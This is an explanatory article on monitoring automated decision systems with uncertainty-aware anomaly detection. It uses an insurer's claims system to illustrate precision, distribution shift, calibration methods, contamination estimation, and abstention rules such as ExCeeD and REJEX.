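# Uncertainty-aware anomaly detection and risk tiers for monitoring automated decisions

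## What is monitored, and what counts as an anomaly

Uncertainty-aware anomaly detection checks an automated decision system while it is in use. A separate procedure flags decisions that look unusual or doubtful and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. Ideally the estimate is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of the decisions given a 2% chance of being wrong turn out to be wrong. Many organisations combine this method with risk tiers, which group decisions or whole systems by how much scrutiny they receive, so that reviewers spend their time where mistakes are likely or serious.

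The monitored system is the AI system that makes the decisions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical example, in which a bank trains a model on the past transactions of customers who did and did not repay their loans. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment, and the bank's system grants or refuses the loan largely on that basis. This removes some of the checks that exist when people make the decisions. Managers can read the rules they wrote for employees, and an auditor can ask an employee for reasons. A model derives its rules from data, in a form that people may be unable to read, and the system may keep no record of why it decided as it did. There is also no clerk with the discretion to stop when a case looks strange.

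The monitor is a separate procedure that watches the monitored system and produces flags and alarms. A flag marks one decision for a person to review. An alarm signals that the stream of decisions as a whole has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for both, because a stream can change without any single case looking odd. After a hailstorm, for example, hail claims might rise from 2% to 20% of an insurer's intake, even though each is an ordinary hail claim.

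Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart at an AT&T production facility in 1924 (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*). He distinguished the variation that any stable process shows from variation with a specific cause, which someone can find and remove. A control chart signals that the process may be out of control but leaves the correction to the operator, and flags and alarms on automated decisions have the same limit.

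### Labels that come late or never

An insurer's system might decide 10,000 claims a day and get 50 wrong, without anyone knowing at the time which 50. A label is the later finding that a decision was right or wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The paper is about hospitals, but the insurer has the same problem, and it affects some mistakes more than others. A customer whose valid claim is refused may appeal, which produces a label some weeks later, while a customer who is overpaid has little reason to report it. The insurer's list of known mistakes will therefore tend to overrepresent wrongful refusals relative to overpayments.

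Without labels, the insurer cannot train a monitor on examples of wrong decisions. The usual alternative, described by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, is a one-class classifier, which learns from the monitored system's own training data what normal cases look like and rejects whatever does not fit. Learning what is normal also separates anomaly detection from the fault detection of the older industrial literature, which, in Chang and Ghafariasl's account, works from known ways of failing and rules written in advance. Anomaly detection looks for any departure from normal operation, including failures that nobody has seen before. The drawback of this broader approach is that the cases that do not fit are not necessarily the ones the system decides wrongly.

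### Three meanings of "anomaly"

The word "anomaly" can mean a rare input, an input from a different source than the training data, or a wrong decision. A case can be any one of these without being either of the others.

A factory owner claims $4 million after a fire. Hardly any claims are that large, but the insurer's training data come from the same customer population and include a few like it, and the system correctly pays. This claim is only a rare input.

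The insurer then takes over a competitor's motor policies, and the competitor's customers start sending in several hundred claims a day for dented doors. The source of the claims has changed, and the training files contain nothing from these customers. But the inputs are common, because the claims resemble thousands of old ones in amount and type of damage, and the system decides them correctly.

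Finally, a customer of twenty years claims for a cracked windscreen, the most common type of claim in the files. The system refuses the claim, which the policy covers. A monitor that looks for rare or foreign inputs would not flag it, although this is the only one of the three cases in which the system has done harm.

Research on monitoring has concentrated on detecting inputs that come from a different source than the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines out-of-distribution data as instances not drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. Detecting them matters because neural networks tend to perform worse on such data than on data from the training distribution. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*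 (Hendrycks, 2016) treated detecting these inputs and detecting misclassified ones as two related problems. The highest probability that the network assigns to any class helped with both, because it tends to be greater for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones.

Guérin and colleagues argue that the relation between out-of-distribution inputs and wrong decisions is too loose to rely on. The scope of a monitored system is the set of inputs x for which its decision f(x) equals the right decision Ω(x), and a perfect monitor flags exactly the inputs outside that set. This definition refers to f but not to the training data, so a retrained system has a different scope and needs a different monitor. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data, and would stay the same if the insurer replaced its model with a much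 better or worse one trained on the same files.

They illustrate the gap with photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, which they brightened step by step. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Accuracy falls as the images move away from the training data, so unfamiliarity has some value as a warning. But a monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct classifications for each mistake it stopped. The network also misclassified 6.3% of the original images, which are in-distribution by any usual standard, so a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would accept all of these errors. There is also no obvious brightness at which an image stops belonging to the training distribution, so anyone who tests a monitor this way has to choose the boundary.

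### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

The anomalies that matter to the insurer are the 50 wrong decisions, and three numbers describe how well a monitor finds them. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of right decisions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong.

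Suppose the monitor catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of right ones. One day's work then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Of 543 flags, 45 are correct, a precision of 8.3%. Eleven out of twelve times the reviewer opens a file in which nothing is wrong. With d for the detection rate, f now for the false alarm rate and π for the share of decisions that are wrong, the general formula is

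precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)),

which here gives 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975), or 0.083. The second term in the denominator dominates, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1. A monitor that caught all 50 mistakes at the same false alarm rate would reach a precision of only 9.1%. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5%, with detection still at 90%, brings it to 15.3%. For every second flag to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

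Precision can also change while the monitor stays the same. If the claims system got worse and made 100 wrong decisions a day, precision would rise to 15.4% with both rates unchanged. An insurer that tracked only precision could mistake this for an improvement.

An 8.3% hit rate can still be useful. Reviewers would find 45 mistakes in the 543 flagged decisions, but only two or three in 543 decisions chosen at random. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because this monitor is right about 95% of decisions, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5%. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about the two summary scores common in research papers. The score that summarises the trade-off between detection rate and false alarm rate takes no account of how rare the cases are, so the one that summarises the trade-off between precision and detection rate is more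 informative when cases are rare.

The shortage of labels makes the detection rate harder to measure than precision. The insurer can measure its monitor's precision by reviewing the flagged claims and counting the mistakes. The detection rate also depends on the five mistakes among the 9,457 unflagged claims, and a reviewer sampling those at random would have to read about 1,900 files to expect to find one. Stated detection rates therefore usually come from test data with known answers, and they apply to live claims only if the mistakes in those claims are of the same kind as the mistakes in the test data.

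### Three kinds of distribution shift

The rates above also assume that next month's claims will resemble last month's. A failure of that assumption is called distribution shift. Dolin and colleagues divide it into three kinds, the last of which they call concept drift.

- Under covariate shift the inputs change while the right decision for any given input stays the same, as when the insurer begins to sell to drivers under 25 and their claims fill the queue.
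- Under label shift the outcomes become more or less common while the cases within each outcome look as they did before, as when fraudulent claims go from 1% to 3% of the total but resemble the earlier frauds.
- Under concept shift the same input calls for a different decision, as when a court rules that existing policies cover a kind of flood damage that the insurer used to exclude.

The court ruling is hard to detect because the claims that arrive the day after it can be identical to those of the day before. A monitor that compares only inputs would then miss the change, so the evidence has to come from labels. Real changes may also combine different kinds of shift. Dolin and colleagues note that when label shift and concept shift occur together, telling them apart takes additional methods and enough labelled cases of each outcome. How shift affects a monitor's guarantees depends on how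 the monitor sets its thresholds.

### What organisations do in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' accounts of these problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. The workshop for federal agencies had 33 attendees, the one for outside experts had 26, and the one for the NIST AI Consortium had 157. (These figures total 216, but the document elsewhere gives a total of more than 250.) The staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

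Looking for wrong decisions is part of functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Practitioners seemed fairly clear about what to monitor in this category but much less clear about how. They lacked good ground-truth data to check outputs against, found drift and declining performance hard to detect, and pointed to the overhead of following a system over long periods. They also wanted baselines, and thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. One attendee called the measuring and recording of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another did not know what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly, a question that control charts also leave open. The document lists as an open question whether the intensity of monitoring should depend on risk, which is the idea behind risk tiers.

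This evidence is qualitative. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, the two smaller workshops were by invitation, and the document focuses mainly on generative AI. It reports the difficulties practitioners named but does not estimate how many organisations monitor their systems at all.

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They take the figure from Muralidharan and colleagues' "A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices," published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024. A later review, *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, credits the figure to Dolin and colleagues instead.

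The original review was about gaps in reporting, so 9% is better read as the share of tools with a reported surveillance plan than as the share that are monitored. A tool may have a plan that its documents don't mention. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found that many of the FDA's decision summaries omitted even the design of the study behind the clearance.

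The figure is also getting old. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* takes its total from the FDA's list as of December 2025, more than a year after the review came out. In the meantime, the FDA has issued draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*. A newer figure, from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, is that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan. This doesn't measure monitoring, because such a plan sets out how the manufacturer may modify a device after authorisation, and a manufacturer can have one without watching for errors.

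Reports of harm do not make up for missing surveillance. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading.

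## From anomaly scores to calibrated probabilities

A monitor that flags claims one at a time usually uses an anomaly score, which ranks cases from ordinary to unusual but has no fixed meaning beyond the ranking. Reviewers can use the ranking to decide which file to open first, but not to estimate how many mistakes to expect or decide when to stop reading. Calibrated probabilities would let them do both, but computing these probabilities requires labels, and the insurer has few. Some methods don't need labels, but they don't estimate the chance of a mistake.

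### The score of an isolation forest

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, is a common detector. *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2020) describes it as scoring a case by how hard it is to isolate from the rest of the data with random splits. To build one tree, the algorithm draws perhaps 256 past claims, picks a feature such as the amount, and splits the claims at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting each part this way until every claim stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A $4 million fire claim tends to stand alone after a few splits, while a windscreen claim stays grouped with many similar claims for much longer. The algorithm builds a hundred or so trees and averages their results.

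The score of a claim x is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(m)), with c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m.

Here h(x) is the average number of splits it takes to isolate x, m is the number of claims in each tree, H(m − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1), and c(m) is the average depth expected in a random tree of that size. For 256 claims, c is about 10.2. A claim that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 5.3 scores 0.7.

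This calculation does not use any information about whether the insurer decided the claim correctly. The factory owner's fire claim could score 0.7 even though the system was right to pay it, and the wrongly refused windscreen claim could score 0.4. Among claims that score 0.7, the share decided wrongly might be one in ten at one insurer and one in a thousand at another.

*Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) makes the same criticism of most detectors and proposes DevNet, whose scores for normal cases should follow a standard bell curve. A user can then treat any score above 1.96 as an anomaly at 95% confidence. A normal case exceeds 1.96 with probability 0.025, while the paper's 0.05 covers both tails. The insurer needs a different probability, that a decision scoring above 1.96 is wrong. If 2.5% of its 9,950 correct decisions a day scored that high,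 about 249 would be flagged falsely. Even if all 50 mistakes were flagged too, precision would be only 16.7%. Conformal p-values have the same limitation because they also measure rarity among normal cases.

### What calibration requires

Let p̂ be the monitor's stated probability that a decision is wrong, and let Y equal 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The monitor is calibrated if

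P(Y = 1 | p̂ = c) = c

for every value c that it states, whether 2% or 30%.

A calibrated monitor can still be useless for deciding which claims to review first. Since 50 of the day's 10,000 claims are wrong, a monitor that assigned 0.5% to every claim would be perfectly calibrated, but it would rank no claim above another. Calibration is also an average over all cases with the same stated probability, so it can hide errors within groups. If half the decisions at 2% are windscreen claims with an error rate of 1% and half are hail claims with an error rate of 3%, the monitor is calibrated overall but overstates the risk for windscreen claims and understates it for hail claims.

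To check calibration, the insurer has to label a random sample of decisions assigned the same error probability and count the mistakes. If that probability is 2%, about 20 of 1,000 decisions should be wrong. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, and falls between 11 and 29 (1.1% to 2.9%) about 97% of the time. A count in that range is compatible with good calibration but is weak evidence for it, because if the true error rate were 3%, the count would still be 29 or lower nearly half the time. With 10,000 labels the range narrows to roughly 1.7% to 2.3% (173 to 227 mistakes), but at ten minutes a file the review would take almost 1,700 hours. Appeals can't replace the random sample, because customers contest refusals far more often than overpayments.

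### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

Recalibration methods turn scores into probabilities by fitting a function to labelled cases. Suppose the insurer has reviewed every decision from one day and rounded the isolation forest's scores to one decimal. For each score, the table gives the review results and the probabilities that three methods would assign to a new claim.

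| Score | Claims | Wrong | Observed rate | Platt | Isotonic | Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10–0.12% |
| 0.4 | 3,000 | 15 | 0.50% | 0.31% | 0.47% | 0.47–0.49% |
| 0.5 | 1,497 | 6 | 0.40% | 0.97% | 0.47% | 0.47–0.49% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.5–3.7% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 7 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 6.9–7.9% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 75–100% |

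Platt scaling, which John Platt developed for a type of classifier called a support vector machine, assumes an S-shaped curve. In the form that Perini and colleagues give,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = 1 / (1 + exp(αs + β)).

The method finds the α and β that make the observed labels most likely, here about −11.4 and 10.33. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with few labels, but the shape of the curve is fixed. At a score of 0.5 the curve gives 0.97%, more than twice the observed rate, because no S-curve can stay flat from 0.4 to 0.5 and then climb as steeply as these data do.

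Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It goes through the observed rates in order of score and, wherever the rate falls, merges the neighboring groups and assigns them their combined rate. It repeats this until no rate falls. Here the rate drops from 0.50% at a score of 0.4 to 0.40% at 0.5, so the method pools those claims and assigns both scores 21/4,497, or 0.47%. It matches the other observed rates in the table exactly, including the 100% at a score of 0.8, which is based on three claims.

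Venn-Abers prediction shows how much one more label could change a probability based on so few. The method adds a new claim to the labelled set as a right decision and runs isotonic regression to get a probability p₀. It then repeats the regression with the claim labelled as a wrong decision to get p₁. At a score of 0.8 the two runs give 3/4 and 4/4, so the insurer gets a range of 75% to 100%. At 0.3, where 5,000 claims have labels, one more label barely changes the probability. If the insurer needs a single number, it can use p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 80% for the claim at 0.8.

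The method guarantees that the probability computed with the true label is calibrated if the new claim and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The insurer doesn't know in advance which of the two probabilities that is, so it has to keep both. Exchangeability fails once new claims differ systematically from the labelled ones. All three methods need new labels when the insurer changes its claims system, because the error rates in the table apply to the old one.

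### Choosing a threshold without labels

An insurer without such a table has to choose a cut-off on the scores directly. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2023) describes the usual rule, which is to flag a share of cases equal to the contamination factor γ, the expected share of anomalies in the data. With γ at 0.5% the insurer flags the 50 highest-scoring claims of the day, and with γ at 2% it flags 200. If the detector ranked every anomaly above every normal case, the right γ would catch all the anomalies with no false flags, but the insurer would need labels to know γ.

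Setting γ correctly is also not enough if the scores rank the claims poorly. In the table, the 50 highest-scoring claims are the three at 0.8 and about half of those at 0.7, and they contain only about six of the day's 50 mistakes.

Some methods rescale the scores so that a share γ of the cases receives a probability above 0.5. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis list several, which use a linear function, a sigmoid or the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, but the methods don't use labels. Such a method would give each of those 50 claims a probability above 50%, although only about 13% of them are wrong. Another way to deal with missing labels is to generate artificial anomalies and train on them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior*, Perini and colleagues (2025) warn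 that artificial anomalies may make the detector worse if they are unrealistic or indistinguishable from normal cases.

### Estimating the contamination factor

Perini, Bürkner and Klami estimate γ from unlabelled data and report a distribution of plausible values instead of a single guess. Their method takes four steps.

1. Ten detectors, isolation forest among them, score every case. The method puts the scores on a common scale, so that each case becomes a point with ten coordinates and higher values mean more anomalous.
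2. It describes these points as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, whose number the user does not have to fix in advance. It assumes that each cluster contains only anomalies or only normal cases.
3. It ranks the clusters from most to least anomalous, putting those with high and tightly grouped scores at the top. For each cluster it estimates the probability of being anomalous given that the next one up is. No cluster can be anomalous unless all those above it are.
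4. It adds up the shares of cases in the top clusters and weights each total by the probability that exactly those clusters are anomalous.

With w₁, w₂ and so on for the clusters' shares of the data and S for the scores, the result is

p(γ | S) = Σₖ P(exactly the top k clusters are anomalous) × p(w₁ + … + wₖ | S).

The user sets the curve behind the probabilities in step 3 by guessing how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies and how likely it is that more than 15% of the data are anomalies. Both guesses default to 1%. The method also caps γ at 25%.

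Suppose the top cluster contains 0.5% of the insurer's claims, the second 1.5%, and the third the remaining 98%. The top cluster is anomalous with probability 0.99. If it is, the second is also anomalous with probability 0.4. The 25% limit excludes the third. Then γ is 0.5% with probability 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, 2% with probability 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and zero with probability 0.01. This treats the clusters' shares as known, although the method estimates them with uncertainty too. The mean of γ is 1.1%, which would make the insurer flag 109 claims, all 50 in the top cluster and 59 of the 150 in the second, although the two likely values of γ correspond to flagging 50 or 200. Perini and colleagues note that the distribution can have several peaks, and they want practitioners to see them so that they can use domain knowledge to choose between them.

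They tested the method on 20 benchmark datasets and two sets of measurements from wind turbines on which ice can form. The mean of the estimated distribution differed from the true γ by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.033 for the best of 21 competing threshold-setting rules, a statistical outlier test. The method ranked first on eight datasets and second on six, so it has a modest lead. The distributions were also well calibrated, since the share of datasets whose true γ fell inside an interval was never more than 10 percentage points from the stated probability. Flagging by the estimated γ instead of the true one lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, by about 12%, compared with 13% for the next-best rule. That comparison used only the detectors that performed best on each dataset with the true γ, and choosing them requires labels.

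Setting the two guesses anywhere between 0.01% and 10% made little difference. The paper gives the resulting errors as 0.252 to 0.32, apparently a typo for 0.0252 to 0.032, since the default error is 0.026.

An average error of 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, is tolerable where a tenth of the data are anomalies, but the insurer's share of wrong decisions is 0.5%, and 2.6% of its daily intake is 260 claims. The error may well be smaller on data with few anomalies, since the average covers datasets with very different values of γ. More importantly, the method estimates the share of cases in unusual clusters, which equals the share of wrong decisions only if the claims system is wrong on exactly those cases.

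### How likely a flag is to survive retraining

Even with γ fixed, the threshold depends on which past cases happened to be in the training data. The ExCeeD method (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2020) estimates how likely the monitor would be to flag the same case if it had trained on another sample of the same size.

It first counts how many of the n training cases have a score no higher than that of the new case. With t for this count, it estimates the probability that a randomly drawn case would score no higher as

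p̂ = (1 + t) / (2 + n).

The added 1 and 2 come from starting with a uniform prior and updating it on the training cases. Next, ExCeeD considers a fresh training set of n cases. The monitor would flag the new case if fewer than γn of them outscored it, so at least n(1 − γ) + 1 would have to score no higher. The probability of this is a sum of binomial terms,

P(flag) = Σ C(n, i) p̂^i (1 − p̂)^(n−i), for i from n(1 − γ) + 1 to n,

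where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The confidence in a flag is P(flag), and the confidence in leaving a case unflagged is 1 − P(flag).

With 100 training cases and a contamination factor of 0.1, the sum runs from 91 to 100. For a case that outranks 92 of the training cases, p̂ is 93/102, or 0.912, and the sum is 0.61. The table shows how quickly the confidence rises on either side of the threshold.

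| Training cases outranked | p̂ | Flagged now? | P(flag) on a new sample | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.84 | No | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 0.89 | No | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 92 | 0.91 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 0.94 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 99 | 0.98 | Yes | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

Perini and colleagues call p̂ the outlier probability, but it estimates the case's rank and can be misread as the probability that the case is an anomaly. Ranks average about one half over all cases, so if p̂ were a calibrated probability, about half of the cases would have to be anomalies, whereas only a tenth are in this example.

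The formula also gives odd results when the training set contains only normal cases. The monitor then sets its threshold at the highest training score, and the confidence in flagging a case that scores above every training case is p̂ⁿ. This is 0.37 for 100 training cases and approaches 1/e (about 0.368) as the training set grows. A larger sample of normal cases is more likely to include one with an extreme score, which offsets the gain from having more data. Since ExCeeD uses only ranks, a claim slightly above the highest training score gets the same confidence as one far above it.

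The ExCeeD paper tested the method by retraining detectors on 1,000 random subsamples of the training data and recording how often each test case got the same verdict. The test covered 63 combinations of three detectors and 21 datasets. The average squared gap between ExCeeD's stated confidence and the observed frequency was 0.020, compared with 0.027 for a baseline that treated every verdict as certain. ExCeeD beat this baseline in 52 combinations according to the paper's tables, though its text gives at least 54. The baseline did so well because most verdicts do not change when the training data do. ExCeeD also beat Platt scaling in 62 combinations and isotonic regression in 59, but those methods estimate the chance of an anomaly and were not designed to predict whether a verdict would change.

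### Abstaining when confidence is low

A monitor that knows which of its verdicts are unstable can decline to give them and pass the cases to a person. Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, built such a rule, REJEX, on top of ExCeeD. They distinguish abstaining because a case is unlike the training data from abstaining because it lies close to the threshold. Anomalies are often unlike the training data, so a detector that abstained for that reason would refuse to judge the very cases it exists to find. REJEX therefore abstains only near the threshold. It measures confidence as

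M = |2P(flag) − 1|,

which is 0 when a flag is as likely as not and 1 when the verdict is certain, and it abstains if M ≤ 1 − 2e^(−T). The constant T is the same for all datasets, so the rule needs no labels. Perini and Davis used T = 32. This is a very strict standard, since a verdict stands only if the chance that another sample would reverse it is below e^(−32), or about one in 80 trillion.

In the example with 100 training cases, no flag would meet this standard. Even if a case outranked all 100, another sample would reverse the flag about once in 16 million times, which is still too often, so REJEX would abstain. More data makes the standard attainable. For an insurer with 10,000 training claims and a γ of 0.5%, the plain threshold would flag 50 of every 10,000 new claims. By the formula, REJEX would flag about 13 and abstain on about 110, made up of 37 that the plain threshold would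 flag and 73 just below it.

In monitoring, though, a person opens the file whether the detector flags a claim or abstains. REJEX would thus lengthen the insurer's review list from 50 claims to 123. At the error rates in the earlier table, the longer list would contain about 11 mistakes instead of six. The insurer could have had the same list by setting a lower threshold. Abstention makes more of a difference where a flag takes effect without review, for instance by automatically blocking a payment.

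Perini and Davis also prove a limit on the number of abstentions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new cases on which REJEX abstains is at most

t₂ − t₁ + 2√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Here t₁ and t₂ mark a band of ranks around the threshold that contains every abstention, and they lie roughly √(T/(2n)) to either side of 1 − γ. (The theorem as printed states the converse, that REJEX abstains on every case in the band, but the proof establishes the version used for the limit.) For the insurer, with δ at 0.05, the band runs from about 95.5% to the top rank, and the limit is 7%, or 700 claims a day, far above the 110 from the direct calculation. The limit guarantees that REJEX won't abstain on most claims, and it tightens as the training set grows, but the direct estimate is more useful for planning. In the experiments, the direct estimate nearly matched the actual share of abstentions on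 most datasets and was least accurate on small ones.

The experiments covered 34 datasets and 12 detectors. Each false flag or missed anomaly carried a penalty of 1, and each abstention carried a penalty of γ, the highest value at which abstaining on every case is no worse than calling every case normal. REJEX abstained on 12.9% of cases and reduced the average penalty per case from 0.148 without abstention to 0.121. The best alternative, which trains a second detector using the first one's predictions as labels, reached 0.125. Using the training data's true labels to choose REJEX's abstention threshold reduced the average penalty by only about another 0.6%.

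These savings depend on the cost of abstaining. If abstaining costs γ and γ is 0.5%, a mistake costs 200 times as much as a review. For an insurer whose adjuster spends $20 worth of time on a file, the average mistake would have to cost $4,000 to match that ratio. Perini and Davis also tested false flags or misses that cost ten times as much, and abstentions that cost a fifth as much. REJEX did well in each case, but they did not test more expensive abstentions. They acknowledge that the method cannot handle costs that differ from case to case. It also always abstains on some cases, which raised the costs of very accurate detectors in about 5% of the experiments.

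### When abstention beats handing over cases at random

A stable verdict can be wrong. The refused windscreen claim looks like thousands of others, so a monitor would leave it unflagged after training on almost any sample, and ExCeeD's confidence in that verdict would be close to 1. More training data can make the problem worse. With γ at 0.1, a case that outranks 92% of the training data has a confidence of 0.61 when there are 100 training cases and practically 1 when there are 10,000, although the case is no more likely to be a true anomaly. Perini and Davis acknowledge this limitation, and measure stability because measuring how likely a verdict is to be correct would require labels.

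Their results nevertheless suggest that unstable verdicts were wrong more often than others. If REJEX had abstained on 12.9% of cases at random, the average cost would have been about 0.143, counting each abstention at the average γ of the 34 datasets. The actual figure was 0.121, which implies that roughly a third of the verdicts it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 15% of all verdicts. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the errors are misjudged anomalies in benchmark data, so the pattern may not hold for wrong claims decisions.

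Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ALARM*, state the general condition. Suppose a system decides cases itself when its uncertainty is low and hands the rest to a person who is equally reliable on all of them. Compared with handing over the same number of cases at random,

risk with the uncertainty score = risk with random hand-over + Cov(P(error | case), kept),

where "kept" is 1 if the system decides the case and 0 if the person does. The uncertainty score helps only if this covariance is negative, so that the cases the system keeps are the ones it is less likely to get wrong.

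Suppose 40 of the insurer's 50 daily mistakes fall among 1,000 complicated claims and the other ten among 9,000 simple ones, and that adjusters have time for 500 claims and make no mistakes. If they review 500 claims at random, they correct 2.5 mistakes on average. If the uncertainty score sends them only complicated claims, they correct 20, and the covariance is −0.00175, or 17.5 fewer mistakes per 10,000 claims than with random selection. If it sends them only simple claims, perhaps because near-identical simple claims fall on either side of a threshold, they correct about 0.6, which is fewer than with random selection. The theorem assumes that adjusters do not find complicated claims harder. In practice they may, which would reduce the gain.

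In ALARM, five commercial language models that can interpret images judge the same case. Its uncertainty score combines how much their descriptions differ, how much their reasoning varies, and how likely they are to change their judgments after reading a set of rules. The weights of these three components come from labelled data, so ALARM, unlike REJEX, can learn which kind of uncertainty is associated with error. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,203 home-camera videos, which it had to classify as normal or abnormal, and on 432 photographs of wounds of seven types. It abstained on 5% of cases. Accuracy on the remaining videos was 84.3%, against 81.6% after random abstention, and accuracy on the remaining photographs was 91.7%, against 88.5%. The video figures imply that about 70% of the withheld videos would have been misclassified.

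In the wound test, three of the four other uncertainty scores that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse than random abstention, with accuracies of 84.4% to 88.1% against 88.5%. Reputable uncertainty measures can therefore fail the condition. But a fifth of the data was held out for testing, so 5% of the test set is about 12 videos and only four photographs, and the paper's tables have no margins of error. The comparison with the same models without abstention, which reached 79.7% on the wounds, is also uninformative about uncertainty. Removing cases at random should leave accuracy unchanged on average, so the rise from 79.7% to 88.5% must have another cause, probably the majority vote of the five models used for the higher figure.

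### Which decisions to label

Only labels can establish whether uncertainty goes with error in a particular system, and some labels are unsuitable for this. *How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis, 2023) distinguishes labels used to improve a detector from labels used to measure its performance. A detector learns most from cases it is unsure about, so active learning, a method of choosing what to label, picks cases near the decision threshold. These cases give a biased estimate of performance and lead to a poor threshold for abstention, so setting the abstention threshold requires labels for randomly drawn cases.

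The BALLAD method allocates a labelling budget in rounds. In each round it requests labels for either uncertain cases or randomly chosen ones, depending on which kind changed the detector's output more when last requested. On 18 datasets the average penalty per case was 0.043, compared with 0.055 when the whole budget went to uncertain cases and 0.054 when it went to random ones. The best split depended on the detector. On three datasets where the detector was poor and learned little from extra labels, using the whole budget on random cases gave the lowest penalty, because a good abstention threshold kept the detector's bad verdicts from being used.

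An insurer that reviews only flagged claims, like someone who labels only uncertain cases, can use the results to improve its monitor but not to calibrate it or estimate the error rate among unflagged claims. To do those things, adjusters must also review some claims drawn at random from the whole intake. At an error rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 1,000 claims will contain about five errors.

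## Uncertain, unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

Because labels are scarce, many monitors rely on the monitored system's own uncertainty about each decision, which is easy to collect. Their designers hope that the system will be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data and make most of its mistakes where it is uncertain. Whether each of these holds varies from case to case and depends partly on the kind of uncertainty.

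### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. For example, a customer claims for a damp ceiling, and the photographs fit both a burst pipe, which the policy covers, and slow seepage, which it excludes. More training data would not show which one caused the damage. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data. When the insurer receives its first claim for a delivery drone that fell through a greenhouse, a lawyer may find the answer obvious, but the system has not been trained on similar claims.

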